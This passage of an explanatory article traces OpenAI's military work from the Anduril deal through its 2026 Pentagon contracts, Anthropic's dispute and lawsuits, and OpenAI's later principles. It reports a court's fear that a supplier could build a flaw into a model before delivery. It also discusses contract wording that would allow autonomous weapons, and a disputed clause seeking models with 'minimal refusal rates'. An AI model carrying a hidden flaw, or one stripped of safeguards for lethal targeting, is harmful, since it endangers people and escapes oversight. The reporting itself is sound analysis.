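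Another problem with the policy review is that OpenAI was judging a deal it wanted to make. Khlaaf, quoted by the AI Now Institute, criticized later Pentagon contracts that called for AI companies to forecast the risks of their own products. She calls this a conflict of interest and wants independent assessors instead. Her reasoning applies equally to the Anduril review. An internal reviewer may well reach the right conclusion, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has.

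Another employee worried about OpenAI's reputation, and some of the technology press coverage justified that worry. Gizmodo's headline called Anduril a "killer robot company". But the partnership may have improved OpenAI's reputation with defense customers. Gadjo Sevilla, an analyst at the research firm eMarketer, said in GZERO Media's *The AI military-industrial complex is here* that earning the military's trust could help AI companies demonstrate their safety and win other contracts.

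### Support outside OpenAI and public opinion

Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at CSET and former Pentagon official, was the best-known outside supporter of the deal. The Washington Post published her essay on the partnership on 23 December 2024, which CSET lists under the title *Partnership with AI companies is just what the military needs*.

Earlier that month, she told GZERO Media that the US military needed Silicon Valley's expertise to stay at the cutting edge. She said national security agencies were under pressure to try generative AI and were "not quite sure what they're going to do with it". That is a good reason to involve the people who build the models, since they should know better than most officers where the models fail. It also fits the announced commitment, which was only to explore.

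Probasco's support came with reservations. She worried that the military and Silicon Valley would become too cozy, and that officials would expect technology companies to "save the day", as people once expected of social media. She also thought some of the best uses might be dull, such as press releases and personnel paperwork. Someone could agree with her and still want OpenAI to start with the paperwork, where mistakes do less harm than in air defense.

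Surveys are only indirect evidence of wider public opinion because they covered military AI in general, not this deal. Gallup found that 48% of Americans opposed US development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. When Gallup asked respondents to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, support rose to 53%. So many Americans accept the executives' argument about authoritarian states, even for weapons far more contentious than a drone-warning tool.

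Jungherr and colleagues asked more detailed questions in a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. The survey covered six military uses of AI that differed in lethality and human control. Support fell as automation increased, and was lowest in every country for fully autonomous lethal force. People who saw AI as beneficial were more supportive. Unexpectedly, so were people who saw it as risky, perhaps because some of them consider military AI a strategic necessity.

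A model that advises an operator about an incoming drone is fairly different from the use these respondents liked least. Their answers suggest that most of the public would object less to the deal as OpenAI described it than to a version where the software also decided when to fire.

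## Defense work by other AI companies and OpenAI's later Pentagon contracts

In the month before the Anduril announcement, two of OpenAI's competitors opened their models to the US military. On 4 November 2024, Meta exempted US defense and security agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use of its Llama models. Bloomberg reported at the time that Meta would also make Llama available to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 7 November, Anthropic agreed with Palantir and Amazon to supply its Claude models to US intelligence and defense agencies.

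| | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | US agencies and contractors, including Anduril, and four allied countries | US intelligence and defense agencies, through Palantir and Amazon | Anduril, for counter-drone systems |
| Classified work | Possible, since users run Llama themselves | Yes, up to secret level | No, OpenAI told its staff |
| Stated limits | Exception to the military ban for the US and those four allies | Anthropic's usage policy, relaxed for foreign intelligence analysis | Defense of US personnel and facilities |
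| Who enforces them | In practice, the user | Anthropic, by contract | OpenAI and Anduril, on unpublished terms |

OpenAI's deal had the narrowest purpose of the three, but it was also the only one built around a specific battlefield task. Meta gave up the most control, because anyone who downloads Llama can run it where Meta can't monitor it. Anduril therefore already had a model it could run at a remote base without a network connection.

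Anthropic went furthest into classified work. It had rules for its military customers, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes them as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

That autumn, according to WIRED, OpenAI turned down Palantir's invitation to join its FedStart program and told staff that the program was too risky. FedStart lets software companies reach government agencies through systems that the government has already approved. One possible reason for OpenAI's refusal is that FedStart could have opened its models to many agencies and purposes, while OpenAI knew in advance what Anduril wanted them for.

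Nusca (2024), in *Palantir, Anduril, SpaceX, OpenAI could partner to bid for U.S. defense contracts*, relayed a Financial Times report that Palantir and Anduril were trying to form a group to bid jointly for government work, hoping to take business from Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Boeing. These were only talks, but they suggest that Anduril saw OpenAI as a possible partner well beyond drone defense.

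### Why the companies moved when they did

A week before the Anduril announcement, Hays (2024), in *The new 'land grab' for AI companies*, attributed much of the shift to money. Generative AI was costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and companies needed to show a return. By Fortune's count, the Pentagon had paid AI companies only about $1 billion over two years, which was little compared with those costs. The stronger argument is that early contracts could lead to more business. As a former defense official told Hays, "Once you get in, you want to expand."

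In its later lawsuit, Anthropic told the court that the Pentagon's measures against it could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", mostly because defense contractors would also have to stop buying from it. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years.

The companies themselves preferred to cite rivalry with China as their reason for defense work. That rivalry justifies the work better than it explains the timing, since the United States and China were already rivals in 2018, when Google left Project Maven. China mattered more directly to Meta. Days before Meta opened Llama to the US military, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military ties had adapted the model for their own use.

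The war in Ukraine helps explain the Anduril deal, because it showed how much damage cheap drones can do. But the war was already almost three years old in December 2024, and it does less to explain why an intelligence agency would want Claude to sort documents.

Government demand fits the timing better. Hays reported that several defense and intelligence agencies were already testing models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and the White House had just told agencies to use AI more. Employees had also become less resistant to defense work, partly because layoffs had made them warier of protesting. Money and demand probably explain most of the shift, although one AI executive admitted to Hays that most AI products were "not that useful yet".

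Google followed in February 2025 by dropping two promises it had made after the Maven protests. It had promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and not to build surveillance tools that violated international norms. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies that share democratic values should support national security. OpenAI had made almost exactly the same argument in October 2024.

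### The Pentagon contracts of 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI received its own Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million. A month later, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI's July award appears to be the June contract listed again, so the two amounts should not be added together.

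Under the awards, the four companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own, for uses far beyond drone defense, including combat, intelligence and office work. OpenAI was now working directly for the Pentagon rather than through Anduril or Microsoft.

CDAO said in the announcement that it was giving staff access to generative AI models through several Pentagon systems, including "Edge Data Mesh nodes". Anduril was building the Pentagon's edge data mesh under its $100 million contract of December 2024, so generative AI models had reached Anduril's network by mid-2025. The office did not specify which companies' models ran there, so it is unclear whether any came from OpenAI.

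### Spoken orders for drone swarms

In early 2026, OpenAI joined two defense companies in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for swarms of drones. Unnamed people told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' orders and would not fly the drones, connect to their weapons or have authority over targets.

This is a narrow role, but mistakes in it could be serious. If a commander says "hold fire on the trucks by the school and follow the one heading north" and the model drops the first half, the software that flies the drones might carry out the faulty instruction exactly as given. Having the commander confirm a written version would catch many such errors, if there were time to read it.

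Google withdrew from the contest on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting its proposal and after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Its proposal had been among the successful ones. Google had dropped its public pledge on weapons a year earlier, but its internal reviewers could evidently still influence whether it took on a project.

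### "Any lawful use" and Anthropic's refusal

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all contracts for AI services. The clause prevents a company from adding its own restrictions to those already in law.

OpenAI accepted this condition in February, when it made ChatGPT available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for staff. In *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, Albergotti (2026) reported that the company had spent months considering whether its employees would tolerate the move. Some employees supported it because they didn't want xAI's Grok to gain an advantage. OpenAI supplied the same ChatGPT that the public used, so the model could still refuse some requests that the contract allowed. Google and xAI had accepted the condition earlier and, according to Albergotti, had also removed some restrictions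 from their models.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with calling the company a danger.

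Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Donald Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. The same day, Hegseth announced the designation and barred defense contractors from doing business with the company.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures in March, and the government appealed, according to Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026). On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She noted that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it.

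On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. In the majority's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's finding about access doesn't fully address this fear, since a company could in principle build a flaw into a model before delivering it. But any AI supplier could do this, and the government had conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

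On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work. The Pentagon's technology chief confirmed that 90% of the department's classified AI workload had already left Anthropic by September, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

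### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, under which the Pentagon cannot use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

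OpenAI's published contract wording is looser than its red lines. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The contract bars it from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The main Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force and does not ban autonomous weapons. Using the system to direct a weapon that the policy permits could therefore comply with the contract but cross OpenAI's red line as most readers would understand it.

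OpenAI replied that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so the Pentagon could not gain new permissions by changing them later. However, in the published passage on weapons, only the directive has a date, and that date appears in a sentence about testing, not in the one on human control.

The technical safeguards are more convincing. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer. It runs its own safety software, can update the filters that look for misuse, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the Pentagon. An autonomous weapon that must work offline could not rely on a model supplied this way. But a cloud model could still choose targets before launch or send instructions to a drone that stays connected, so OpenAI goes too far when it says the arrangement makes autonomous weapons impossible.

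Anthropic had stricter wording but little means of checking compliance, while OpenAI accepted weaker wording but, by its own account, kept much more technical control. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic is harder to understand because the Pentagon accused the company of being able to interfere with its own model, then gave OpenAI a continuing role in operating one.

Within days, on 2 March, OpenAI published an amendment to the surveillance terms that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying personal data from commercial sources. Intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. These terms improve on the first version, which had barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of private information. However, the word "intentionally" could still permit the use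 of data about Americans that the military collects while looking for something else.

### The protest at OpenAI

Before OpenAI signed, employees of OpenAI and Google wrote an open letter asking their leaders to stand with Anthropic and refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. TechCrunch counted more than 60 signatures from OpenAI and more than 300 from Google on 27 February. Two weeks later, employees of both companies, in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

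Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's robotics lead, resigned on 7 March. She accepted that AI had a role in national security, but wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She objected largely to the haste, and Sam Altman had already conceded part of her complaint when he called the deal "definitely rushed". The amendment of 2 March suggests that more time would have improved the contract.

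This protest was more public than the one over Anduril, and the agreement was much broader. The protest did not stop the deal, though public criticism may have helped bring about the new surveillance terms.

### The July 2026 principles

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI published principles for its national security and law enforcement work. The principles also apply to its existing Pentagon work. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes listening sessions with staff and help from an outside expert, David Kris.

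OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, uses that evade the law or oversight, and high-stakes decisions without "appropriate human judgment". It also addresses automation bias, one of the main worries about the Anduril deal, by asking for human judgment that is "meaningful in practice, not merely formal".

But appropriate judgment, as OpenAI defines it, "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must make informed decisions about the conditions, such as the type of target, the area and the duration. A commander might satisfy the principles by authorizing drones to attack armored vehicles within a certain valley for two hours and letting the software pick each vehicle, although the drones would be autonomous weapons in the usual sense. OpenAI describes its February ban on directing autonomous weapons as consistent with the principles. Contracts can be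 stricter than the principles, but the principles would not require a future contract to include that ban.

The principles also allow work on targeting, subject to "heightened scrutiny", and on offensive military operations. OpenAI says the same capability can be offensive or defensive depending on how it is used, so it no longer draws the line there and instead argues for judging each project separately. This leaves little of its 2024 assurance that its military work was defensive. Critics of the Anduril deal had made much the same point about capabilities, but as a reason to stay away from weapons.

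OpenAI compares those judgments to case law and says they will make the principles clearer over time, but it promises to share the precedents only within the company, as far as secrecy allows. Outsiders will therefore not be able to check whether OpenAI applies its principles consistently, as they can with courts, which publish their case law.

### The contract papers of September 2026

In September, The Intercept published details from more than 400 pages of contract documents it obtained by suing the government. The documents cover the 2025 awards to all four companies and later amendments. The companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models and future AI developments, and to take part in simulated crises. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on missions and threats and give them test data for military uses. One stated aim was to refine the models for "intelligence analysis,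 cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

OpenAI's amendment of 27 February allows the Pentagon to send the company's engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The government blacked out all of its section on "System Oversight". The Google and xAI documents have no such section, but it is too early to conclude that OpenAI negotiated better oversight. The government had not yet released those two companies' agreements for classified networks.

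In the most disputed passage, one version of OpenAI's contract called for the company to test and refine "mission models" for national security, defined as models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept that this version was an early Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the final contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI.

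The government's handling of the papers makes these denials harder to assess. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing marked this one as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. A separate paper signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version with the same number. OpenAI's denial is specific and the Pentagon supports it, so the clause probably isn't in force, but it is less certain that OpenAI never signed a version containing it.

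The clause could have had an innocent purpose. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. ChatGPT could similarly refuse requests from an analyst studying a foreign missile. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, reads the phrase as "little or no safeguards on the model being used", which is possible but goes beyond the wording. The clause's significance depends largely on which requests the Pentagon wanted the model to stop refusing, and the released papers don't specify any. The final contract of 27 February has a section on mission models under the same heading, but the government blacked out all of the section's text.
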